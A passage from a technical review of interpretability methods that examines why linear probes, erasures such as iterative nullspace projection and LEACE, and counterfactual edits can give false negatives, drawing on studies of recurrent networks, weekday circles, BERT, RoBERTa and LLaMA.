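| Numbers in the vector | Linear swap, single tokens | Linear swap, pairs | Magnitude edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

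A toy version from the same paper shows how the magnitude code works. Give each symbol $i$ a vector $x_i$, and store a sequence as

$$h = x_{i_1} + 0.4\,x_{i_2} + 0.16\,x_{i_3} + \dots$$

The network stores each token at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. Relative to the first token's scale, the later scales add up to at most $0.4/(1 - 0.4) \approx 0.67$, so the first token dominates the sum and the output layer picks it out. The network then receives this token as its next input and subtracts $x_{i_1}$, which leaves the second token dominant. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network removes the tokens one at a time, like the layers of an onion.

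In this code, a symbol has the same direction at every position and only its size differs. No subspace can therefore contain the second token without also containing the first and the third. To replace the token at position $j$, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between two learned symbol vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for that position:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}),$$

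where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. When they fixed the parameters so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, accuracy fell to 21%.

The successful edit is also a vector addition, so the assumption of separate subspaces failed, not vector arithmetic itself. But the researcher has to know which token is stored at position $j$ to subtract it. A linear swap does not need this information because it overwrites whatever is in the subspace.

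The swaps' 0% scores count only exact matches with the expected sequence, so the swaps may still have changed the output. A linear erasure, by contrast, might have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that they had found where the network stores the second token. In the toy version, the average $h$ differs between sequences with different second tokens, so erasure would remove the directions of the symbol vectors. Those directions also carry every other token, so the whole output would be disrupted.

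In the networks with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a small neural network used as a general-purpose non-linear probe recovered 4%, and a probe that peels off one token at a time recovered 97%. Replacing a linear probe with a generic non-linear one may therefore fail to find the information, even when the network itself reads it easily.

Csordás and colleagues ran a positive control to test whether the linear swap might have failed because the search for subspaces doesn't work in small networks. They trained networks that did not receive their own output during the repeat phase and so could not peel off tokens. With 64 numbers, these networks solved the task, and the linear swap of pairs reached 95% accuracy. The method can therefore find subspaces in a vector of that size when they exist. The control can't show whether the same is true for 48 numbers, because networks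 of that size did not learn the task well without feedback.

The middle rows of the table show the same wrong-variable failure as Othello-GPT. In the networks with 256 numbers, the linear intervention on single tokens reached only 18%, which might have led a researcher who tested nothing else to suspect a non-linear code. The linear swap of pairs reached 97%. At another size, the same architecture learned a truly non-linear encoding for the same task.

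Csordás and colleagues attribute the effect of size to crowding. A network needs about 300 directions to give every symbol its own direction at every position, but only 30 for the magnitude code. The largest networks had room to store each position separately, which they did by sharply closing different groups of gates at different times. The smallest closed all their gates gradually and together, which produced the shrinking scales.

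The magnitude edit also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, where the linear swap worked perfectly, so its success alone cannot establish that a network uses a magnitude code. For the smallest networks, the evidence is that the magnitude edit worked and the linear swap failed, together with the result of the control and the pattern of the gates.

### A caption that a linear classifier missed

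Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, built the relation they were looking for into the training data. They wrote "cat" on every photograph of a cat and "dog" on every photograph of a dog, varying the word's rotation and size at random. They then trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, to tell the animals apart. The network should classify an image as "dog" exactly when the word "cat" is absent.

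To look for this relation inside the network, they trained a classifier to detect the caption from the third layer's activations. The classifier had the same structure as all the layers after the third and started from the network's weights. They reasoned that if the remaining layers could not learn to detect a concept, that concept could not affect the network's output either. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the same activations.

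Each relation's score measured how consistently the caption classifier's output corresponded to the network's own decision on a set of images, with a score around 50% meaning no measurable relation. With the non-linear classifier, the score was 78% for "an image classified as a dog has no cat caption" and 89% for the converse. With the linear classifier, the scores for all four relations tested were nearly the same, so they did not reveal the built-in relation.

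A linear test at this layer would therefore have missed a concept that was there by design. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili attribute this to the layer's depth, because early layers represent low-level features and a word at a random angle and size isn't yet linearly separable. A linear test might detect the same caption a few layers later.

This is weaker evidence than the edits in Othello-GPT and the recurrent networks, because Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili compared two classifiers and changed nothing inside the network. Their classifier also started from the weights of the network it was compared with, so the two could agree for reasons unrelated to the caption. A second network, trained with random captions, reduces this worry because the same method found no tangible relation between the caption and the class at a later layer.

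### Weekdays on a circle

Curved encodings are an intermediate case, because a curve can lie in a linear subspace without lying along one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". These models are far larger than the networks described so far, but the task was simple enough for the researchers to work out the encoding. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama correctly answered 29 and 143.

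For each layer, they trained a linear probe to map the representation of the starting day, numbered $\alpha$, to the point $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$. They then replaced the network's point on the circle with that of another day and set everything outside this plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire representation with one from a prompt about that day.

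The circular edit also usually did better than swapping only the five directions in which the representations varied most, possibly because the rest of the vector still encoded the old day after the swap. In the circular edit, Engels and colleagues had averaged out the rest because they expected it to contain backup copies of the day. But the two edits also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

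Engels and colleagues compared the circular edit with these larger edits, not with an edit along one direction, but the geometry predicts how a one-direction edit would fail. If Monday is at 0° on a circle of radius 1 and the other days follow at intervals of about 51°, the vector that moves Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38,\ 0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday, at 154°, gives a point at 136°, which is still closer to Thursday than to any other day. When Engels and colleagues moved the representation to points inside and outside the circle, they found that Mistral reads the day from the angle. Mistral should therefore still read the day as Thursday after this edit, and a researcher who tested the vector on Thursday would get a false negative.

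Swapping the whole plane avoids this problem and is still a linear intervention by the definition used here. The problem arises when the chosen subspace has too few dimensions, which can easily happen if a researcher codes the days as the numbers 0 to 6 and fits a single direction to them. If the days are instead coded as seven separate labels, LEACE would remove the circle entirely.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim point out in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) that other researchers have reported a helix for numbers, citing a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark. A simplified helix shows what one direction would miss there. Let a network encode the number $n$ as

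$$h(n) = \big(n,\ \cos(2\pi n/10),\ \sin(2\pi n/10)\big).$$

A linear probe for the size of the number would rely almost entirely on the first coordinate. If a researcher erased that coordinate, the other two would still determine the last digit, so a task that depends only on last digits could be unaffected. Changing 23 to 26 properly requires adding 3 to the first coordinate and rotating the other two by 108°.

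The position of an edit matters as much as its shape, and so does the choice of plane. Engels and colleagues found that the effect of their circular edit dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt, after which editing the original token comes too late. They also fitted one plane to the activations at layer 8 of Mistral and found another with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks representations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both planes gave strong effects at layer 8. When they used the planes at layer 6, the first had practically no effect (the score for preferring the old day over the new was 0.029), while the second still shifted the answer strongly (−2.32). A researcher who tested only the first plane at layer 6 would have recorded a null result even though the model was using the circle.

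### Moving along the curve

An edit that follows the curve can also fail to change the output. Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the average representations of the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they then moved the layer 2 representation along the curve in equal steps. The output barely changed while the representation was near a day's average and changed quickly in between. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28, and found seven minima, one at each day. These low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel.

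A small edit can therefore leave the output almost unchanged even though the network uses the weekday, because the edit doesn't move the representation far enough towards the next day. Moving the representation at layer 28 produced a smoother response. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, although in GPT-2 XL it was clear mainly for movements along the curve.

Gupta and colleagues' other experiment produced a null result that deserves more trust. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the representation towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle encodes time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's representation along the curve had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

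By itself, this null result could have been another false negative. But they also moved the representation by the same distance in a direction outside the circle, along the difference they had measured between late and early times, and the predicted hour changed by one to two hours. So the model used time of day, the later layers could respond to an edit of that size at that token, and the measure could detect the response. The remaining explanation is that position along the circle does not carry the time, at least for these prompts.

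Clock times caused only small shifts in the circle, at most about 6°, whereas neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. These shifts appear to be a by-product, because phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

### From small networks to large ones

These cases show that linear tests can fail on trained networks as well as on hand-built examples. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers wrote most of these papers after a linear test had failed or because they expected one to fail. A count of the published cases is therefore a poor guide to how likely a linear test is to fail for a concept picked at random.

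In small networks, researchers can rule out other explanations for a null result. The recurrent networks pass all their information through one vector, so a failed swap can't be due to a second copy at another token. In Othello, the rules determine the board after every move, which gives researchers exact labels and an exact list of legal moves to score against. In a language model, a concept could reach the output through many tokens and layers, so a null result has more possible causes, and they are harder to tell apart.

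It is unclear whether magnitude codes occur in large models. Wider networks were more linear on the same task, which suggests that width makes magnitude codes less likely, but large language models also represent far more concepts. Csordás and colleagues argue that a language model's vectors may have just as little room for what they must represent, and so could also be pushed toward magnitude codes. They did not test this on transformers.

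A linear code can also fit many more features into a vector than it has dimensions. Engels and colleagues work with the hypothesis that networks do this by giving features nearly perpendicular directions, which causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. The magnitude code suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, but Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot serve as a general memory from which a network retrieves any item at any time.

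The wrong-variable error should carry over to large models more readily, because it requires only that the network's own variable differ from the researcher's label, whatever the network's size. In Othello there were few candidate variables, and the symmetry of the game makes "mine" and "yours" an obvious choice in hindsight. Nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a concept such as honesty or intent in a language model. If a linear test of such a concept fails, relabelling the data takes less work than building a non-linear edit, and relabelling was enough in Othello-GPT.

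## Erasure experiments in language models

Researchers don't know in advance how a large pretrained language model encodes a concept such as part of speech, so they erase whatever a linear probe can detect of it and compare the damage with that of a control. In the best-known experiment of this kind, amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues erased information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer and found that the model predicted words just as well as before. Later work gives reasons to distrust such null results. In one experiment, erasing the correct answer barely changed how often a classifier gave that answer.

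### Iterative nullspace projection

Elazar and colleagues erased each concept with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its directions from the representations. Let the columns of $H$ be the representations of many tokens. The first probe, a linear support vector machine, has a weight matrix $W_1$ with one row for each label. The projection $P_1$ maps every representation onto the nullspace of $W_1$, the set of vectors that $W_1$ maps to zero. Then $W_1 P_1 H = 0$, so the probe gives every token the same scores. The next round trains a new probe on $P_1 H$ and removes its directions too. The rounds stop when the newest probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

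The rounds combine into a single projection $P$ onto the intersection of all the nullspaces. Each round removes one direction per label, so erasing a concept with many labels removes many directions. Erasing coarse part of speech (12 labels) took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions, while erasing the ends of phrases (two labels) took 11 rounds and removed 22.

### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six linguistic properties, one at a time, from BERT's final representations. They measured how often the model still predicted the right word, and how much its probability distribution over words had changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

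"Amnesic Probing" uses two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second, a selectivity control, tests whether the erasure also removed other information. It attaches a learned vector for the property's true label to each erased representation and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the original drop.

The table gives the results for the unmasked setting, in which BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

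| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy before | After random control | After erasure | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
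| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by fewer than 5. Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower performance, although probes could predict them accurately. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure.

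However, the more directions Elazar and colleagues removed, the more accuracy fell, both for the properties and for the random control. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to say which property matters more. It also weakens the null results, because the two properties that had no effect were the two with the fewest directions removed. Removing 22 or 36 random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.25 points, so the control doesn't show that an edit of this size could have had a visible effect.

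An average over all words can also hide large differences between types of words. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech in the masked setting, in which BERT has to guess a hidden word from its context, and broke down the results by part of speech. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.29% to 16.64%. Accuracy on nouns fell from 42.91% to 34.26%, and the random control also lowered it by about 4 points. A test set made up mostly of nouns would have shown a much smaller effect for the same model and the same erasure.

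### What the phrase-boundary result licenses

Elazar and colleagues drew the narrow conclusion that phrase boundaries are not important for word prediction at this part of the model and even slightly harm it.

The task explains part of the result. In the unmasked setting, the word is already in the input, so BERT mostly has to reproduce it, and phrase boundaries add little to that. In the masked setting, which is closer to how BERT was trained, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while the control lowered it to 57.46%. Erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%, while the control lowered it to 57.27%. The distribution over words also changed about three times as much as under the control. These effects are small, but they are in the direction expected if BERT uses phrase boundaries.

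The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier in the network, and tested this by erasing boundary information from one layer at a time. In the masked setting, erasure did the most damage at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. A researcher who tested only the last layer, with the words visible, would have missed these effects.

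It is also unclear whether everything after the edit is linear. If it is, the null result would be much stronger. Elazar and colleagues describe the step after the encoder as the embedding matrix, which is linear. But the prediction head in the released BERT models applies a dense layer, a smooth non-linear activation and a normalisation before multiplying by the embedding matrix. The description does not make clear whether they made their edit before or after these steps.

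Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) later replicated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They list two components for word prediction: a linear transformation and a "sequential container", a PyTorch module that chains several operations. They had to remove the container for the selectivity control, and without it, accuracy after one of their erasures of coarse part of speech was 0.19% instead of 86.87%. The container must therefore apply essential operations between the edit and the output, and it may well be the non-linear step. If the original experiment had the same set-up, BERT could have used a non-linear encoding of phrase boundaries that the erasure left intact.

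The result does support the limited claim that, when BERT can see the word, its prediction head hardly depends on the directions from which linear probes read phrase boundaries. The divergence was only 0.01, so the probabilities of the other words barely moved either.

### Erasing the correct answer

Nobody knows, independently of erasure experiments, whether BERT needs phrase boundaries to predict words. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses a task where the relevant features are known. The task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In each example, the second sentence replaces a noun phrase in the first with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. "I saw a dog" entails "I saw an animal", but negation reverses the direction of entailment. The right answer therefore depends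 on exactly two features: the relation between the two phrases, and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of entailment (its monotonicity).

They applied iterative nullspace projection to the last representation before the classification head. These are the results for a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) that got 79.79% of the examples right before the edit:

| Erased feature | Probe accuracy before and after | Change in task accuracy (points) |
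|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | 80.58% → 40.23% | +0.06 |
| Monotonicity | 87.65% → 41.43% | −0.09 |
| Both features together | 64.48% → 20.53% | +0.32 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.05% → 40.56% | −1.57 |

A model could solve the task with a shortcut that avoids both features, although Rozanova and colleagues think this unlikely. Such a shortcut can't explain the last row, where they erased the answer itself, because a classifier that is right four times out of five must be using information about the answer in its last representation. Erasing the answer is therefore a positive control, and it failed. A second RoBERTa model lost 16.53 points when they erased the answer but only 1.67 when they erased both features.

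Rozanova and colleagues attribute the null result to the small size of the edit. The features have few labels, so the procedure removes few directions from a very large representation, which may hold the same information many times over. They argue that non-linear encodings don't explain the result, because the model's final classification layer is linear and could not use them.

Their own results cast doubt on that reason. If everything after the edit were linear, the model's head would be a linear classifier that got 78.2% of the answers right on the erased representations. But the linear probes, which they had trained for this purpose, got only 40.6% right. Extra linear copies of the answer can't explain the gap, because the probes would have detected them. The standard classification head for RoBERTa has a dense layer with a non-linear activation before its final linear layer. A head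 like that could use a non-linear trace of the answer that the probes missed. Badly trained probes could also produce this gap, so the evidence for a non-linear trace is strong but not conclusive.

Rozanova and colleagues reversed the edit to get a more informative test. Amnesic probing replaces $h$ with $Ph$, which discards the concept subspace. Their variant, mnestic probing, replaces $h$ with $(I - P)h$, which keeps only the concept subspace. They fed the result to the classifier after each round, as the number of retained directions grew.

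When they kept only the directions for the correct answer or for the two features together, accuracy rose almost at once, much faster than with random directions. The rise was nearly as sharp for the relation between phrases, but for monotonicity it was not much faster than with random directions. So the classifier can get the answer from the concept subspace alone, but it can also get it without that subspace. A null result from amnesic probing cannot distinguish such a classifier from one that ignores the concept subspace.

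In mnestic probing, accuracy is bound to rise as more of the representation is restored, so the result depends on a noisy comparison with random directions. In some draws, as few as three random directions matched the accuracy of the full representation, while other draws did far worse. Rozanova and colleagues therefore recommend using many random baselines instead of one.

### Amnesic probing with better erasers

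Because iterative nullspace projection removes far more than it needs to, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with two more precise methods, LEACE and mean projection. For each label, mean projection takes the difference between the average representation of tokens with that label and the average of all the others, and projects out the resulting directions. This removes at most one direction per label. The table shows word accuracy in the unmasked setting, where BERT started at 94.12%, with the random control in brackets:

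| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 8.74% (4.67%) | 14.60% (4.86%) | 72.95% (90.21%) |
| Mean projection | 79.49% (93.98%) | 65.39% (93.85%) | 86.87% (94.05%) |
| LEACE | 86.82% (93.71%) | 70.96% (94.01%) | 90.18% (93.95%) |

With the newer methods, erasing any of the three properties has a larger effect than the control, but the effects are much smaller than the original experiment suggested. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points in the 2020 experiment and by 4 points with LEACE.

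In the first row, dependency labels and fine part of speech count as null results because the random control did even more damage than the erasure. This looks like a fault in the control. For dependency labels, it removed 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space, which leaves nothing, so no erasure could be expected to do worse. The resulting accuracy of 4.67% is also exactly what Elazar and colleagues got in the masked setting when their erasure of dependency labels had removed all the information.

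Iterative nullspace projection finds directions that overlap. In the masked setting, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 738 directions for dependency labels, but removing them lowered the rank of the representations by only 425. The edited vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the originals, compared with 0.19 under a control that removed the same number of random directions. Such a control can therefore change the representations more than the intervention does, which can make a real effect look like a null result.

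LEACE has smaller effects than iterative nullspace projection, and much of the difference is probably collateral damage from the projection. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true dependency labels, accuracy recovered to 96.58% after LEACE but only to 87.06% after iterative nullspace projection. However, because LEACE changes as little as possible, it also leaves non-linear traces of the concept as intact as possible, while an eraser that removes hundreds of directions is likely to destroy some of those traces by accident. The precision of LEACE therefore makes its positive results easier to trust, but not its null results.

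The replication did not retest the original null result, because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities or phrase boundaries. They expected little from these data anyway, since they thought all three methods were unlikely to work well on them. Elazar and colleagues had interpreted the same result as a finding about BERT, and the experiment cannot show which interpretation is correct.

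*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the word probabilities of GPT-2 and Llama 2, rather than a probe, to measure what LEACE leaves behind in each model's last representation. For verb number, the study took the component in the concept subspace from an unrelated context and measured how much the choice between forms such as "walk" and "walks" still depended on the rest of the representation. If the concept subspace held all the information about number, the rest would carry none.

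On this measure, LEACE removed 78% of the information about verb number in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama 2. The average over all tested concepts, including French grammatical gender and opinions in restaurant reviews, was 64%. The models could therefore still get about a third of the information from outside the concept subspace. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether this remainder is encoded non-linearly or comes from features that merely correlate with the concept. For instance, if writers mostly use a verb in the plural, its meaning alone would reveal its number.

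Erasing grammatical gender in the French model did not significantly reduce how often it produced the right form of an adjective. Guerner and colleagues attributed this to the model being smaller and trained on less data.

### Recovery after an erasure in an earlier layer

When researchers edit an earlier layer, later layers can restore what was removed. In the recovery test by Elazar and colleagues, erasing coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers of unmasked BERT lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 5.72 to 12.69 points. Erasures in the second half of the network, which leave fewer layers to rebuild the information, lowered it by 16.57 to 46.39 points. The input word probably helps with recovery, because a word such as "the" has only one likely part of speech. BERT could therefore work out the part of speech again even if no copy of the label survived the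 erasure.

The effects on word prediction follow the same pattern. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of unmasked BERT at a time. The edit changed accuracy only mildly up to layer 8 and reduced it most at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect. Early edits would have weak effects if later layers undid them, so these results are poor evidence that BERT ignores part of speech in early layers. When the word was masked, an erasure at layer 2 was much harder to undo, and layer 3 was among the layers where part of speech mattered most.

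A recovery test can therefore show that an edit did not last, but it can't confirm that one did, because it relies on linear probes and a later layer might use the concept without ever making it linearly readable. Elazar and colleagues urge caution about causal interpretations because their erasure removes "only linearly-present information". They also note that amnesic probing doesn't depend on a linear eraser, so others can substitute a non-linear one.

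### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can restore a concept that was erased at an earlier layer. One way to address this is concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. This wasn't feasible with iterative nullspace projection, which damages a model so much that repeated use turns its output into gibberish.

Scrubbing has to proceed in order, because an edit at one layer changes the representations at all later ones. An eraser fitted to the unedited model might no longer fit. Belrose and colleagues therefore go through the network as follows:

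1. Compute the representations that enter the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the scrubbed representations through the layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the result, and continue in this way to the last layer.

They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test them. They label the results perplexity, but the unit is bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is the score of a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token according to how common it is.

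| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| Frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, while scrubbing part of speech more than doubled the error of every model. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is hard to interpret because scrubbing made three of the four Pythia models worse than a baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to predict common words, so the scrubbing must have done other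 damage. An older eraser, spectral attribute removal, raised the error more in all seven models, and Belrose and colleagues note that using it would have led them to overestimate the effect of part of speech.

Scrubbing removes whatever later layers rebuild in linear form, but not a concept that a layer computes and uses immediately. The way Belrose and colleagues applied it may leave another gap, because they edited each block's input just after the normalisation step. In LLaMA and Pythia, this step is on a branch off the residual stream, so the edit changes the block's input but not what the stream carries past the block. Unless the output layer also has an eraser, it could still receive the concept directly from the stream.

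Part of speech is also an easy target, because almost every word a model predicts depends on it. Belrose and colleagues say that scrubbing still needs to be tested on much narrower concepts, where a null result would be more likely and harder to interpret.

### A case for linear erasure

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) erased narrower concepts and argued that a linear method was enough. They trained small transformers from scratch, with three encoder and three decoder layers, to translate English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". They then tested whether the models could handle such a phrase when it described an indirect object, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

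The full models got 47.0% of these new sentences right in translation and 55.3% with logical formulas. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each model for a better-performing subnetwork, a subset of its weights, and found some that scored above 91%. They erased information about sentence structure to see how these subnetworks solved the task.

When Kumon and Yanaka erased all information about phrase boundaries, the accuracy of these subnetworks fell close to zero. Erasing all dependency labels had the same effect when the task was to produce logical formulas, but not when it was translation. Accuracy fell much less when they erased only the structure of phrases that describe an indirect object, which a model following the rules of grammar would need. They concluded that the subnetworks partly rely on a method that doesn't use sentence structure.

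This conclusion rests on the accuracy that remained after a linear erasure. It would be wrong if the subnetworks encoded the relevant structure non-linearly, and Kumon and Yanaka give two arguments against this possibility. First, erasing all of the structure nearly destroyed performance, so they infer that most of it must be encoded linearly. Second, they trained linear probes on the encoder's last layer after each scrubbing. In almost every case, the probes labelled no sentence completely correctly, and the highest score was 9.7%. They conclude that the effect of non-linear features "should be negligible".

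Neither argument is decisive. The collapse shows that the models rely on something in the linear subspace for sentence structure as a whole, but not how they encode the much narrower feature behind the conclusion. The probes were linear, so they could not have detected a non-linear encoding. Their scoring was also strict, because a probe had to label every word in a sentence correctly. A probe that labeled about 70% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get only about 3% of ten-word sentences entirely right.

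In another experiment, Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which a relative clause describes an indirect object, as a hint to the right rule. The full models then did about 40% better on the new sentences, but with the narrow feature erased, they improved only slightly. The gain therefore depended on information that linear scrubbing can remove, which makes this experiment a positive control for the narrow erasure. However, the models trained without the hint may have encoded the feature differently. Kumon and Yanaka also caution that results from such small models, trained on artificial sentences, may not carry over to larger ones.

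## Counterfactual edits in language models

After erasing a concept, a researcher can usually predict only that the network will do worse. A counterfactual edit gives the concept a different value, so the researcher can predict which way the output should move and more easily tell a real effect from accidental damage. A null result is still ambiguous. Researchers found no sign that one question-answering model used syntax, but a follow-up a year later found evidence that it did. The follow-up attributed the earlier null result to redundant copies of the information, not to a non-linear encoding.

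### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced AlterRep in 2021 and used it to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between "is" and "are". In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the masked verb should be singular because its subject is "skater". A model that wrongly placed the verb inside the relative clause would match it with "officers" and predict "are".

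The concept subspace came from linear classifiers trained to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one. The training data had 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, plus two sets of 4,800 sentences with no relative clauses. The sets share their vocabulary. For example, "liked the book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, to keep overt number agreement out of the subspace.

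Eight rounds of iterative nullspace projection gave eight perpendicular directions. Let $w_i$ be one of them, with length 1. The edit is a flip, which changes each coordinate inside the subspace to

$$w_i \cdot h' = \pm\,\alpha\,|w_i \cdot h|,$$

with a plus sign to place the verb inside the relative clause and a minus sign to place it outside. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives an exact mirror image for every coordinate on the wrong side of the boundary, and Ravfogel and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$. A verb with coordinates −0.5 and 0.2 would get 2.0 and 0.8 when moved inside the clause.

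The size of the edit depends on the coordinate's original value. A coordinate of −0.01 becomes only 0.04, so a representation close to the boundary barely moves, even though the classifiers' predictions change. Such an edit passes a manipulation check based only on the predicted label, but could still be too small to affect the model's output.

Ravfogel and colleagues edited only the masked verb's vector, at one layer at a time, then let the remaining layers run. They used 1,750 test sentences for each construction and measured the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the total probability of "is" and "are". In BERT-base, editing the vector to represent the verb as inside the relative clause raised this error probability when they edited any one of layers 5 to 8 of 12, by as much as 14 percentage points at layer 7. Subspaces from one type of relative clause also affected sentences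 with other types, but less strongly.

Making the same edit in ten random subspaces, as a control, sometimes caused very small changes, but these did not follow the predicted pattern. The real edit had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause.

On the full test set, the reverse edit, which correctly places the verb outside the clause, lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. But the average error probability was only 8% before the edit. When Ravfogel and colleagues looked only at sentences that BERT had got wrong, the same edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points. A researcher who had run only this edit, and only on the full test set, could have recorded a false negative.

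The edit also made BERT prefer the correct verb in up to 30% of the sentences it had got wrong. This is weaker evidence than the drop in error probability, because accuracy on these sentences started at 0%, so any disturbance could only raise it.

### The layers that did not respond

Linear probes detected relative clauses with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial word embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that all of these layers encode relative clause boundaries, but that BERT uses only the middle layers' information in the way English grammar requires. The second conclusion rests on null results at the other layers, and the researchers' own caution about linear analysis of a non-linear network applies to those results.

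The null results are less conclusive in early layers. The edit changed the representation of only one token, and the words of the relative clause kept their original representations. Later layers could use attention to recompute from those words whether the verb was inside the clause, and so undo the edit. BERT might therefore depend on the boundary information at layer 3 even if editing it there did not change the output.

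A true negative is more plausible after layer 8. By then, BERT may already have used the clause boundary to choose the verb's number, and the boundary may remain readable only because no later layer removes it from the residual stream. In that case, the edit would have no effect even though the network used the concept at an earlier layer.

The success at layer 7 is only a partial positive control for the other layers. It shows that the measure can respond to an intervention and that the procedure can find a usable subspace in BERT, but the layers differ in their encoding and in how much computation follows them. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with subspaces of up to 64 dimensions, which makes it less likely that eight directions were too few.

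The same pattern appeared in other BERT models. Edits had the predicted effect in layers 12 to 17 of 24 in BERT-large, layers 4 and 5 of 8 in BERT-medium, and one layer each in two four-layer models. No layer of the two-layer BERT-tiny showed the effect, but random edits changed the predictions of small models more, so a real effect would have been harder to detect there. These results support the claim that edits work best in the middle layers. They don't rule out repair after early edits, because every model received the edit at a single token.

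### A question-answering model that seemed to ignore syntax

"The girl saw the boy with the telescope" has two readings, which give different answers to "Who had the telescope?" Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used such sentences to test whether BERT models use syntax. They edited the models' representations to encode one reading or the other and checked whether the output changed to match.

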